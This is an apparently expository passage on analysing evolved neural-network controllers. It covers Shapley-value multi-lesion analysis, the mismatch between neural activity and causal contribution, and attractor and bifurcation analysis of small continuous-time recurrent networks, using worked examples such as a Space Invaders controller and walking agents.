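As an example, take a network with three parts that scores 100 if C and at least one of A and B are intact, and 0 otherwise. Single lesions give a loss of 0 for A, 0 for B and 100 for C. The Shapley values come from the six possible orders:

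| Order of restoring the parts | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

A and B now get some credit, and C still gets the most. The earlier approach would also credit all three parts, but in this example it would not determine how much. If A and B each contribute *a*, C contributes the remaining 1 − 2*a*. For any *a* between 0 and one third, some permitted curve fits all eight lesion patterns perfectly, so C's contribution could be anything between one third and 1. An agent's scores usually vary by degrees, which narrows the range of contributions that fit, and this may be why the values were stable in the evolved controllers.

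The Shapley value is unique because it is the only formula that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Symmetry: two parts that always make the same difference get the same value.
- Null player: a part that never makes any difference gets zero.
- Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the whole network, if a network with nothing intact scores zero.
- Additivity: if one score is the sum of two others, a part's value for the sum is the sum of its values for each.

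The last condition is convenient for foraging agents, whose fitness is food minus poison, because a neuron's value for fitness is its value for food eaten minus its value for poison eaten. Fakhar and Hilgetag use "additivity" for what game theorists usually call efficiency.

These axioms guarantee a fair division of credit, but the resulting numbers give little information about how parts work together. The table below compares four invented pairs of neurons. In each pair, the intact network scores 100, and the values for A and B are the same.

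| How the score depends on A and B | Loss from removing A alone | Shapley value of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 50 independently | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 50 | −100 |
| Both are necessary | 100 | 50 | +100 |
| The network works with both or neither, but fails with one | 100 | 0 | +200 |

The first three pairs have identical Shapley values, although a single lesion distinguishes them. In the last row, which is the paradoxical pair again, adding A raises performance by 100 when B is present and lowers it by 100 when B is absent. A's average contribution is therefore zero, even though losing A alone is disastrous. A part that does nothing always gets a value of zero, but a part that affects performance can get zero too.

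The interaction in the last column is another measure from the same framework. Fakhar and Hilgetag calculate it by treating the two parts as a single unit, finding that unit's Shapley value, and subtracting the value of each part when the other is lesioned. The result is positive if the parts contribute more together than the sum of what each contributes alone, and negative if their contributions overlap. *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (2004) uses both contributions and interactions to analyse lesion and deactivation experiments on spatial attention in cats.

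### The number of tests

An exact Shapley value requires the score of every combination of intact and lesioned parts. Eight parts have 256 combinations, but 51 have more than two quadrillion. Early versions of the method therefore suited only small networks. In *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), Keinan's group presented variants that need less computation and used them on foraging controllers with up to 100 elements.

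Zavaglia and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the number of combinations that must be tested. One is to average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. This gives an unbiased estimate, and later orders require fewer new tests because the same combinations often recur. The other is to train a statistical model on the available combinations and use it to predict the remaining scores, so the resulting values depend on the model as well as on the lesions. They needed the second method because their data came from 148 stroke patients, whose lesions they could not choose.

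Researchers can also reduce the computation needed by lesioning larger parts. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues lesion the 256 "experts" (large blocks of the network) in the language model Mixtral 8x7B instead of its individual neurons. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) analyses single neurons in large networks but uses a more efficient sampling algorithm. It reports that a few neurons are critical to various aspects of a network's performance.

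### An evolved player of Space Invaders

The fullest comparison of single and multiple lesions in an evolved controller is Fakhar and Hilgetag's study of the network that plays Space Invaders. Both its wiring and its weights evolved, starting with 12 inputs and six outputs. A separate network compressed each game frame into six numbers, and the controller received the numbers for two frames at a time to capture which way the lasers were moving. Each output neuron stood for one action, including doing nothing.

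After 32 runs of evolution, the researchers picked the network with the highest score, 1,300 points. It averaged 337 over repeated games, which suggests that the high score was partly luck. A human player scores about 1,652, so the network was a mediocre player. It did use its input from the game, because its average fell to 175 when it received noise instead. When the researchers shuffled its weights, it averaged 129.

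The network had 19 neurons and 51 working connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned each neuron and connection separately, with 512 trials of 16 games per lesion. Among the neurons, losing input −1 or input −9 (inputs have negative numbers) did the most harm, while losing neuron 4 or input −5 improved the score. Puzzlingly, the network could lose neuron 0 without much harm, but not that neuron's connection to itself.

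To estimate the Shapley values, the researchers sampled 1,000 random orders and tested about 70,000 combinations of lesions. Neuron 0, which had seemed dispensable, now ranked first. Input −4 had a large negative value, meaning the network did better without it on average. Among the connections, the loop from neuron 0 to itself had the highest value. The connection from −4 to 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made no particular difference.

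The interaction between these two connections was the strongest in the network, so Fakhar and Hilgetag recorded the activity around them. Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing. Input −4 excites it strongly, but its inhibitory loop limits its activity. Input −1 excites neuron 4, the output for one of the actions that the intact network chooses most often. Input −1 tends to become less active when input −4 becomes more active. Without the loop, neuron 0 therefore becomes overactive just as neuron 4 weakens. The network then selects neuron 0, and the player stands still and gets shot.

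| Lesion | What happens to neuron 0 | Effect on play |
|---|---|---|
| None | Its loop holds it down | Normal |
| Loop from 0 to 0 | Input −4 makes it overactive | Severe loss |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | It receives no strong excitation | Little change |
| Both connections | It receives no strong excitation | Restored |
| All 11 connections of neuron 0 | It loses the loop and the excitation together | Little change |

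The last row explains why deleting neuron 0 is harmless, which was puzzling in the single lesions. The deletion removes both the loop and the input that makes the loop necessary. Fakhar and Hilgetag note that the circuit is wasteful. Evolution added a connection to cancel the troublesome input when it could have removed that input.

The network's weights are fixed, so this recovery cannot come from learning or healing. Competition between two outputs and some inhibition are enough to produce a paradoxical lesion effect. This case is less extreme than the invented pair that no rising curve can fit, because only one of the two single lesions does harm here. The earlier method could describe these two connections in isolation by giving the one from −4 a negative contribution.

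The circuit does not explain all the results. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the high value of neuron 0 to its loop, but lesioning the whole neuron removes the input from −4 along with the loop that restrains it. That restraint therefore cannot explain why the neuron ranks first. Its value must come mostly from combinations in which other neurons were also missing, and the circuit does not show what neuron 0 does in those networks. It is also odd that losing neuron 4 improved the score when cutting its connection from −1 lowered it.

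Fakhar and Hilgetag found several other paradoxical pairs, but the number is uncertain. To save computing time, they sampled only 100 orders for the interactions and looked for paradoxes only among pairs more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this cut-off was arbitrary and directly affects how many pairs they found.

### Averages over damaged networks

The explanation of neuron 0 faces a general difficulty with Shapley values, because most of the networks they average over never occur in normal life. When parts are restored in random order, each is equally likely to come back first, last or anywhere in between. In a network of 19 neurons, only one nineteenth of the weight in a neuron's value therefore falls on removing it from the intact network. More than half falls on networks in which at least half of the other neurons are missing.

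Some of these networks are worth testing, because a backup can be detected only when the part it backs up is gone. But evolution never selected a network with 12 neurons missing, so the behaviour of such a network may be accidental. A biologist who wants to know how the intact animal works has no obvious reason to weight all combinations of lesions equally, and an engineer who wants to know how a robot will cope with damage would do better to weight each combination by its likelihood.

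A smaller problem is the score of the fully lesioned network. Fakhar and Hilgetag write that the values add up to the intact score of 337, so a part with a value of 80 accounts for 23% of the performance. But by the formula, the gains in any order add up to the intact score minus the score with everything lesioned, *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅). The efficiency axiom therefore gives 337 only if a fully lesioned player scores nothing. If it scored 148, as random play does, the values would add up to 189 and the same part would account for 42%. The percentages would need correcting, but the values and their ranking would not, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the differences between scores.

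The same issue would arise with Beer's circle-catching agent. If circles and diamonds start from the same positions, an agent that never moves scores exactly 50%, because it gains on diamonds whatever it loses on circles. Crediting the neurons with the whole score would then give them credit for circles that happened to fall on the agent.

The choice of score matters even more. For example, clamping the command neuron off slowed the foraging agents' search for the food zone but not their return to it. A single fitness score combines both behaviours, so the neuron's contribution to fitness would not show that it matters only for the search. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues allowed for this in 2000 by calculating each neuron's contribution to each task separately, along with an index of how specialised the neuron is. The researcher still has to decide what counts as a separate task.

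Even with a well-chosen score, a part's contribution does not explain how the part works. Fakhar and Hilgetag make this point, and their study illustrates it. Shapley values and interactions helped them narrow 51 connections down to two. But they learned what those two connections did by working out which action neuron 0 represented, recording the neurons that fed the competing outputs, and observing what happened without the loop.

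### Whether single lesions are biased

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave "biased" results, which suggests that single lesions are a less accurate estimate of the same quantity as Shapley values. It would be fairer to say that the two methods measure different things. A single lesion shows what happens if one part fails while the rest keeps working. For neuron 0, almost nothing happens, and that result is correct. The researcher makes an error only by concluding from it that neuron 0 has no role in the intact network. Researchers often draw that conclusion, so the warning is still useful.

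One of Fakhar and Hilgetag's arguments does not support the stronger claim. They measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The lesions that changed the correlations most also lowered the score most, but the size of the change was unrelated to the Shapley values. They suggest that the agreement between the change in correlations and the drop in score gives researchers false confidence in single lesions. However, one would expect these two measures to agree, because both came from removing one part of an intact network, while the Shapley values came mainly from networks with many parts missing.

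Work on stroke gives better evidence of bias, though it concerns a different problem. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) took the real brain damage of 581 patients and invented a mental ability that depended on one or two areas they chose from 41, so they knew which areas mattered. Two methods that examined one area at a time gave substantial credit to the wrong areas, even when only one area mattered. Shapley analysis and a machine-learning method that considered all the areas together were much more accurate. The paper also cites comparisons by other researchers that found no clear advantage for methods that consider many areas together.

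A stroke usually damages several neighbouring areas at once, so an irrelevant area can look important because it is often damaged along with a relevant one. This problem does not arise in a simulated agent, where the experimenter can remove exactly one neuron. The stroke results therefore give no reason to doubt that a single lesion in an evolved controller accurately measures the effect of that lesion.

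Single and multiple lesions are most useful together. If a neuron has a high Shapley value but removing it alone does no harm, the researcher should look for a backup or for two effects that cancel. If removing it does great harm but its Shapley value is near zero, the neuron may belong to a paradoxical pair. Fakhar and Hilgetag needed both measures to find the circuit around neuron 0.

### Activity against contribution

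Researchers can misjudge a neuron's importance if they rely on recordings of its activity. Neuron 9 in the hand-made network was active at the right times but had no effect. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, found the reverse, a neuron that was almost silent but contributed a great deal.

Their network had 36 neurons and generated a chaotic signal. Its recurrent connections were random and fixed, and training set only the weights from the neurons to the output, so it was not an evolved controller. The researchers calculated each neuron's Shapley value for the network's output at every time step, rather than for a performance score. Each neuron's contribution was therefore a signal that varied over time, and the 36 contributions added up to the output.

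Neuron 32 made a large contribution, although its activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007 and looks flat next to that of the other neurons. Three neurons with very similar activity made quite different contributions. Across the network, the correlation between a neuron's activity and its contribution ranged from positive to negative.

Fakhar and colleagues explain the mismatch with the simpler case of 30 sine waves feeding into one neuron. If the neuron just adds the waves up, each wave's contribution is the wave itself. If it doubles the total, each contribution doubles. If it squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1, as many artificial neurons do, a wave's contribution at any moment also depends on the other waves. When they have already brought the neuron near its limit, a wave that pushes it further changes the output very little.

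In the larger network, output weights explain part of the mismatch between activity and contribution. Neurons with large output weights tended to contribute more than expected from their activity, since a large weight can give a weak signal a large effect. The researchers saw the same pattern in 50 networks with different random connections. Someone who records from a brain may not know the weights, but the analyst of an evolved controller does, and can multiply each neuron's activity by its outgoing weights before comparing neurons. This accounts for each neuron's direct effect, but not for effects that pass through other neurons.

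The rest of the mismatch is harder to interpret. The network feeds its output back to its neurons, so a lesion that alters the output at one moment also alters everything the network does afterwards. A neuron's measured contribution late in the run is therefore partly due to the intact and lesioned networks' outputs having already diverged. This is a real effect of the lesion, but it doesn't necessarily reflect what the neuron was doing at that moment in the intact network.

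### The influence of one part on another

Researchers can also measure how lesions change the activity of a single part, rather than the agent's performance, to find out how much every other part influences it. Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025) did this for computer models of the human brain in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*. They adjusted a simple mathematical model of each region's activity to match data from 70 healthy young adults. Then, for each target region, they lesioned combinations of the other regions and tracked how the target's activity changed. They used about 7 billion combinations of virtual lesions to map the influence of every region on every other.

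Regions influenced both their direct neighbours and regions to which they had no direct connection. The map most closely resembled a model of communication in which each region broadcasts along many paths at once. The most influential regions belonged to the brain's "rich club", a group of highly connected regions that are also closely linked to one another. Broadcasting along many paths extended their reach even where the underlying connections were weak. The researchers call this the brain's "optimal" communication, but the term refers to how Shapley's formula divides influence. They lesioned a model of the brain, so how well the map describes real brains depends on how well the model does.

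Fakhar and Hilgetag had suggested a similar analysis for their evolved network, to measure what each neuron contributes to each of the others. In the brain models, the map hardly changed when the researchers replaced each region's simple equations with more complicated ones, so the wiring mattered more than the details of how each region behaved. That may not be true of a small CTRNN, because its neurons differ in their biases and time constants, which can determine whether a neuron responds to its input at all and how long the response lasts.

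## Attractors and bifurcations in small networks

A CTRNN can respond differently to the same input depending on its starting state, so knowing what each part contributes is not enough to predict what the network will do. Analysts can use dynamical systems theory to work out where the state will go from each starting point and how this changes with the input.

### A neuron that stores one bit

A single neuron with a connection to itself is enough to introduce most of the ideas. Let its self-weight be 8, its bias −4, and its gain and time constant 1:

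$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -s + 8\,\sigma(s-4) + I$$

A system's state space is the set of all states it can be in. Here the state *s* is one number, so the state space is a line, and the equation gives the direction and speed of movement at every point on it. An equilibrium is a point where the right-hand side is zero, so the state does not change. With no input (*I* = 0), there are three equilibria, at about 0.17, 4 and 7.83.

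The slope of the right-hand side determines what happens after a small disturbance. It is −1 + 8σ′(*s* − 4), where σ′ = σ(1 − σ) is the slope of the logistic function. At *s* = 4 the neuron's output is one half, so σ′ is 1/4 and the slope of the right-hand side is +1. A state slightly above 4 therefore moves further up and a state slightly below moves further down, so this equilibrium is unstable. At the other two equilibria, 0.17 and 7.83, the logistic function is almost flat and the slope of the right-hand side is −0.83. Small disturbances die away there, so these equilibria are stable and are the neuron's attractors. Every state below 4 leads to 0.17 and every state above 4 leads to 7.83, and these two regions are called basins of attraction. A recording would hardly ever show the neuron resting at 4, because any noise pushes it away, but that point is the boundary between the basins.

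The neuron can therefore stay off, with an output of about 0.02, or on, with an output of about 0.98. Its state depends on its history, so it can store one bit of memory. Increasing the input moves the lower attractor and the unstable equilibrium towards each other. At *I* ≈ 1.07 they meet, near *s* = 2.24, and disappear, leaving only the "on" state. By symmetry, the "on" state disappears at *I* ≈ −1.07. A change in the number or stability of attractors is called a bifurcation, and this type, in which two equilibria meet and disappear, is a saddle-node bifurcation.

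An input pulse switches the neuron on only if it exceeds 1.07 and lasts long enough to carry the state past 4. A pulse of 2 has to last just over three time constants. The neuron then stays on until an input below −1.07 turns it off, and the gap between these two switching points is its hysteresis.

The same reasoning applies to any self-weight *w*, for which the slope is −1 + *w*σ′. Since σ′ is never more than 1/4, the slope is never positive if *w* is 4 or less, so the right-hand side crosses zero only once and the neuron has a single equilibrium. If *w* is above 4, the right-hand side rises over a stretch in the middle, and for some range of inputs it crosses zero three times. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives exact formulas for the edges of this range. With a self-weight of 5, the neuron keeps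 its memory only while the input stays within 0.16 of the middle of the range. This margin grows to 1.07 with a self-weight of 8 and to 4.29 with 16. A small disturbance can therefore erase the memory of a neuron whose self-weight is just above 4.

Many robot controllers use the function tanh, whose maximum slope is 1, so their critical self-weight is 1. Checking the self-weights is a quick first step in analysing an evolved network, but it can miss a memory that several neurons share. For example, two neurons that strongly excite each other can store a bit without self-connections.

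### From one neuron to a network

For a network, an analyst usually works through these steps:

1. Hold every outside input at a constant value.
2. Find the equilibria, the states at which no neuron's state is changing.
3. Linearise around each equilibrium, which means replacing the curved equations with straight-line approximations that hold close to it.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of the linearised system, which give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink.
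5. Change the input slightly, repeat, and mark the input values at which an equilibrium appears, disappears or changes stability.

The third step produces a matrix, the Jacobian. Its entry for neurons *i* and *j* is the effect of a small change in the state of neuron *j* on the rate of change of neuron *i*:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{\tau_i}\Big(-\delta_{ij} + w_{ji}\,g_j\,\sigma'\big(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\big)\Big)$$

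where δ is 1 if *i* and *j* are the same neuron and 0 otherwise. For the single neuron, the matrix is just the slope calculated above. A network of *N* neurons has *N* eigenvalues. If all have negative real parts, the equilibrium is stable. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, which attracts the state from some directions and repels it in others. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the state spirals.

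A real eigenvalue passing through zero usually produces a saddle-node bifurcation. A complex pair whose real part passes through zero usually produces a Hopf bifurcation, in which the equilibrium changes stability and a limit cycle appears or disappears. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the state follows repeatedly. A single neuron with a constant input cannot have one, because its state would have to pass the same point in both directions.

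Two neurons can. In one of Beer's examples, neuron 1 excites itself and neuron 2, both with a weight of 10, while neuron 2 excites itself with a weight of 2 and inhibits neuron 1 with a weight of −10. If the biases are 0 and −6 and both time constants are 1, the only equilibrium is the state in which both outputs are one half. The Jacobian there is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.5 & -2.5\\ 2.5 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

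and its eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 2.29*i*. The positive real part means that a disturbance grows, and the imaginary part means that it circles the equilibrium about once every 2.7 time constants. It cannot grow for ever, because the outputs stay between 0 and 1, and there is no other equilibrium where the state could come to rest. It therefore ends up on a limit cycle. The eigenvalues describe only the motion near the equilibrium, so the finished rhythm may have a different period.

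Beer calculated where bifurcations occur in networks of one to four neurons and mapped them against the neurons' inputs. Points where the bifurcation boundaries meet or branch help locate bifurcations that can't be found by examining a single equilibrium, such as the merging of two limit cycles. The formulas need checking against the eigenvalues, because the algebraic condition for a Hopf bifurcation is also met at some saddles where no oscillation begins. The maps quickly become unwieldy as neurons are added. A two-neuron network has six weights and biases, a three-neuron network has 12, and larger networks have too many boundaries to draw.

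Changing a network's weights can cause bifurcations, just as changing its inputs can. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) follows a network whose weights change as it learns. Saddle-node bifurcations created attractors that represented new memories and abruptly destroyed those that represented old ones. Evolutionary mutations also change weights, so one small mutation can add or remove an attractor.

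### Searching for equilibria in larger networks

Finding equilibria becomes difficult when a network has many neurons. Running the network forwards in time leads to stable equilibria, and running it backwards leads to those unstable in every direction, but neither finds saddles. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) describe a numerical search that finds all three kinds. They worked with trained networks, but the method needs only the network's equations, so it also applies to evolved ones.

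Let **F**(**s**) be the list of the rates of change of all the neurons when the network is in state **s**. The search minimises

$$q(\mathbf{s}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\mathbf{F}(\mathbf{s})|^2$$

which is half the squared speed of the network's state. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The analyst records the network during normal behaviour, picks random states from the recording, and has a standard optimisation program adjust each one until *q* stops falling. The eigenvalues at each distinct end point then show whether it is stable.

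One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had 1,000 neurons and three inputs, and had to remember whether the last pulse on each input was positive or negative, so it needed eight memory states. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 equilibria. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. When they gradually strengthened a pulse that changed one memory into another, the network's path passed closer and closer to a saddle before crossing over to the other memory. The saddle has the same role as the unstable point at 4 in the single neuron, but it lies in a space of 1,000 dimensions and could not have been found by eye.

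The search can also stop where the state moves slowly without coming to rest. The single neuron has such a point when *I* = 1.1. The lower equilibrium has just disappeared, but the state still moves slowly past its former position and takes about 26 time constants to reach 4. Sussillo and Barak call this a ghost. They argue that slow points deserve analysis too, since a network that only has to remember something for a few seconds does not need a true equilibrium.

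They studied a 100-neuron network that had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. To do this perfectly, the network would need a plane of equilibria, with one point for every pair of pulses. They found only two true equilibria, along with a sheet of many slow points on which the state drifted very slightly. They ran the network for 1,000 seconds to make the drift visible, whereas a trial took about 30 seconds. *Back to the continuous attractor* reaches a similar conclusion about memories for continuous quantities, and argues that a continuous set of equilibria is still a useful way to think about networks that only approximate one.

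### What the search can miss

A search of this kind finds only equilibria that it can reach from its starting states. Taking those states from normal behaviour is sensible, because equilibria far from the states the network normally visits probably matter little. However, a lesion or an unfamiliar stimulus may push the network into a region that the search did not cover.

Recent studies differ widely in how many starting states they use to search for equilibria. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses 1,000 from normal behaviour. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six for each of two rhythms: the rhythm's average activity and five copies with tiny random changes. Six may be enough to find the equilibrium nearest to each rhythm, but such a small search is poor evidence that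 there are no others. Other search strategies often find a different and larger set of equilibria in the same network.

For some networks, it is possible to check whether a list of equilibria is complete. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) describes an exact method for networks with piecewise-linear neurons and low-rank connectivity, and compares it with an approximate method that refines random guesses. In a network of 128 neurons with 17 equilibria, the approximate method failed to find them all. The exact method does not carry over directly to a CTRNN, because the logistic function is curved everywhere. Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth (2025) note in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* that for large chaotic networks even the location of the equilibria is unknown.

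Minimising speed also cannot find a limit cycle, because the state keeps moving along the cycle. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* presents an algorithm that calculates both equilibria and cycles exactly, again for piecewise-linear networks.

The cut-off below which the analyst accepts a point can also cause errors. At *I* = 1.07, the single neuron is about 0.004 above the value of *I* at which it loses its lower equilibrium. The smallest value of *q* near the ghost is about 0.000009, well below the 0.0001 that Sussillo and Barak used as their limit for slow points. The state takes nearly 80 time constants to pass the ghost, so the ghost works as a memory in a short trial, but an analyst who listed it as a stable equilibrium would wrongly expect the memory to last through a long one. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds* compares each point's speed with the network's speed in normal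 behaviour instead of using a fixed cut-off, which seems better when time scales differ between networks.

Noise causes a subtler problem, because researchers usually switch it off before they search for equilibria. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) runs the search both with and without a correction for noise, since noise added to a neuron's input, before the curved response function is applied, can move the equilibria. Suppose rapid noise adds 1 to the input of the single neuron's logistic function half of the time and subtracts 1 the other half. The function curves upwards when the neuron is off, so the increases raise the output more than the decreases lower it. On average, the lower equilibrium moves from 0.17 to about 0.28, which hardly matters here but would matter in a neuron close to a bifurcation.

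### A step as a series of switches

In the late 1990s, Beer's group applied this kind of analysis to small CTRNNs that had evolved to make a leg walk. In each step, the foot goes down and the leg pushes the body forward, then the foot lifts and the leg swings back to its starting position. This rhythm is a limit cycle, and the eigenvalues at a single equilibrium would explain little about it.

The network is easier to analyse because its neurons do not all change at once. For much of the step, it stays close to a temporarily stable state. Then some of its neurons switch together while the input they receive from the rest remains almost constant. The group called such a set of neurons a dynamical module. While a module switches, the analyst can treat the other neurons as fixed inputs and study only a few neurons at a time. A neuron may switch on with one set and off with another, so a module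 is not a permanent part of the network.

The two-neuron oscillator illustrates the idea if neuron 2 is much slower, with a time constant 100 times that of neuron 1. Neuron 1 has a self-weight of 10, so with a constant input it could store one bit. It has two stable states as long as neuron 2's output is between 0.32 and 0.68.

| Stage | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2's output | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
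| 1 | On | Rises slowly to 0.68 | The "on" state disappears |
| 2 | Switches off | Stays near 0.68 | Neuron 2 loses its excitation |
| 3 | Off | Falls slowly to 0.32 | The "off" state disappears |
| 4 | Switches on | Stays near 0.32 | Neuron 2 receives excitation again |

Neuron 1 is the dynamical module in stages 2 and 4. The length of stages 1 and 3 depends on how far apart the two thresholds are and how fast neuron 2 moves between them. It is roughly a third of neuron 2's time constant. The analyst can also predict that a mutation that increases neuron 1's self-weight will move the thresholds apart and slow the rhythm.

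Other changes cancel each other out. Both thresholds stay where they were, and the rhythm hardly changes, if neuron 1's self-weight rises from 10 to 12, its bias rises from 0 to 1.2 and the inhibition from neuron 2 strengthens from −10 to −14.4. This would be hard to predict by comparing the two lists of weights. Beer's group also found coordinated parameter changes in the evolved walking controllers that left the dynamics essentially the same. They used dynamical modules to explain the length of each phase and to predict the effects of other changes. These findings also matter for comparing many evolved walkers whose weights look unrelated.

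The method requires the switches to be well separated. With equal time constants, the two-neuron circuit still oscillates, but neuron 2 changes while neuron 1 is switching, so neither has a constant input and the cycle can't be divided into stages.

In some walkers, the leg provides the changing input. Gallagher and Beer, in *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents*, evolved a one-legged agent that had to walk underneath falling objects. Its CTRNN had 15 sensory neurons, four interneurons and three motor neurons, two to swing the leg left or right and one to put the foot down. They removed selected neurons and found that the swinging came mainly from the two swing neurons and the sensors for the leg's angle. As the leg moves, the changing input from these sensors switches the pair of neurons from one attractor to another, passing through a range in which several attractors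 exist. Sweeping *I* back and forth past ±1.07 in the single neuron works on the same principle.

While no object is in view, the agent swings its leg with the foot raised. When an object crosses one of the effective side sensors, that sensor silences an interneuron that had been keeping the foot up. The interneuron's activity follows the rhythm of the leg, so the sensor can silence it only while the leg is swinging towards the object's side, and the agent steps in the correct direction. Once the object is overhead, the central sensor inhibits the swing neurons and shifts the network into a mode in which the foot neuron never reaches its threshold. Gallagher and Beer's explanation is qualitative and relies partly on the circuit's similarity to walkers they had analysed before, so the evidence for the exact sequence of bifurcations in this agent is indirect.

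### A robot that keeps turning

The obstacle avoider of Pasemann and colleagues has two motor neurons that excite themselves and inhibit each other. This network is simple enough to analyse almost completely by hand. Pasemann and colleagues trace the robot's behaviour to three hysteresis effects. Each motor neuron's self-connection produces a narrow one, which affects how far the robot turns at an obstacle. Mutual inhibition produces the third, which is much wider and which the robot needs in corners and dead ends.

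Their simplified version of the controller, with weights set by hand, shows how different the widths are. The self-weights are 2, the mutual weights are −3.5, and each neuron receives a distance reading with a weight of −7. The readings range from −1, when nothing is near, to 1, when an obstacle is very close. In the open, both readings are near −1 and both wheels turn forwards.

In a corner, the readings on the two sides may be almost equal. If the motor neurons did not inhibit each other, each would hold its state only while its reading was within about 0.08 of zero. With mutual inhibition, a wheel going forwards helps to keep the other going backwards, and vice versa, so the robot can keep turning in the direction it has started for any equal pair of readings between about −0.58 and 0.58. This range is more than seven times as wide, and an analyst who looked only at self-weights would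 miss the connection that produces it.

### Attractors that the network never reaches

All these calculations hold the input constant, but a moving robot's sensor readings change constantly. If they change slowly, the network stays close to an attractor and the analysis predicts its behaviour well. If they change quickly, the network may always be moving towards attractors that it never reaches.

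The single neuron shows how large the error can be. With a constant input of 2 its only attractor is "on", and with −2 its only attractor is "off". Switching on takes just over three time constants. If the neuron starts in the "off" state and the input alternates between these values every two time constants, it stays off, although its attractors might lead one to expect it to switch on and off with the input.

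Hülse, Wischmann and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamical Systems in the Sensorimotor Loop*, found two practical cases of this. One was an evolved controller for a walking machine's leg, with one sensor, three motor neurons and only four connections. One motor neuron had a self-weight above 1, and with a constant input it had two stable outputs, near −1 and 1. When they plotted its output against its input during normal walking, the hysteresis loop was much wider than the analysis with constant inputs predicted. It shrank towards the predicted width only when the leg moved extremely slowly. The extra width is a delay, which they think contributes to the leg's slow, smooth movement.

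The other case was a sound filter that they derived from evolved robot controllers and built around the same kind of neuron. They fed it a tone that rose from 100 to 1,000 Hz, updating the network 48,000 times a second. At low frequencies the output jumped between its two states. Above about 300 Hz, when each cycle lasted fewer than 160 updates, the output stayed in the lower state. The equilibria for each input value were the same at every frequency, so listing them would not have shown that the circuit was a filter.

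An equilibrium can still explain behaviour that never comes near it. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-neuron network to produce 51 different sine waves, with a constant input specifying the frequency. With this input included, they found an equilibrium in the middle of each cycle, with two unstable directions. The network's state circled well away from these points, but the imaginary parts of the unstable eigenvalues closely matched the required frequencies. To find out why, they examined the motion along all 51 cycles and found that its linear part was always at least twice as large as the first correction to it. This may not hold for the two-neuron oscillator, so the same check is worth making before using eigenvalues to explain a rhythm.

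For some controllers, holding the input constant removes the behaviour. In the decentralised version of the rolling ring, an arm begins to swing back and forth before the ring starts to roll, although Hülse and colleagues found no connections in its network that could produce a rhythm. The motor takes time to carry out each command, and the sensor for the arm's position strongly inhibits the motor neuron, so each movement eventually triggers its reversal. The rhythm exists only in the loop through the motor and the sensor, so an analyst has to treat the network and the arm as one system to find it.

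## The dynamics of controller, body and environment together

To treat a controller and its body as one system, as the rolling ring's arm requires, researchers write one set of equations for everything that changes. If **s** is the state of the network and **x** the state of the body and its surroundings, then

$$\frac{d\mathbf{s}}{dt} = \mathbf{F}\big(\mathbf{s}, I(\mathbf{x})\big), \qquad \frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = \mathbf{G}\big(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{o}(\mathbf{s})\big)$$

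The sensor signals *I* depend on where things are, and the movements depend on the outputs **o** of the motor neurons. Researchers call this a coupled system because neither equation can be solved without the other.

Two more robots described by Hülse and colleagues show how the body and surroundings can contribute to behaviour. A light-seeking Khepera stands still in front of a lamp even though the outputs of both its motor neurons flip between 0 and 1 at every update. The robot has too much inertia to follow these flips, so it responds to their average, 0.5, which its motors treat as zero speed. An extended version of the controller also receives the level of a simulated energy store, which drains steadily and refills only in front of a lamp. The robot leaves the lamp when the store reaches about 0.8 and returns later. The pace of this slow cycle depends on how fast the store drains and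 fills and on how the robot moves.

Beer analysed the circle-catching agent as a coupled system, looking first at the agent and object together, then at how each affects the other, and finally at the neurons and connections responsible.

### Two bundles of trajectories

Two of the 16 equations for the agent and its object describe the object's horizontal distance (*x*) and height (*y*) relative to the agent. The equation for height is *dy/dt* = −3. Because *y* always falls, the coupled system has no equilibrium, limit cycle or other attractor. Every trial is a transient that ends when the object lands, so the outcome depends on where the trajectories are at that moment. A line of starting positions 100 units wide has to shrink to a small region around *x* = 0 for circles, but split and spread outwards for diamonds.

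Beer tried several combinations of variables and found that plotting *x*, *y* and the output of interneuron 9 gave the clearest picture. In this plot, the 24 evaluation trials with a circle form two bundles, one mainly for objects that start on the left and the other mainly for those that start on the right. The bundles wind round each other as the agent scans. They cross three times, then meet a fourth time on the midline and stay there. From then on, both follow the path of an object that started directly overhead, and the agent catches the circle.

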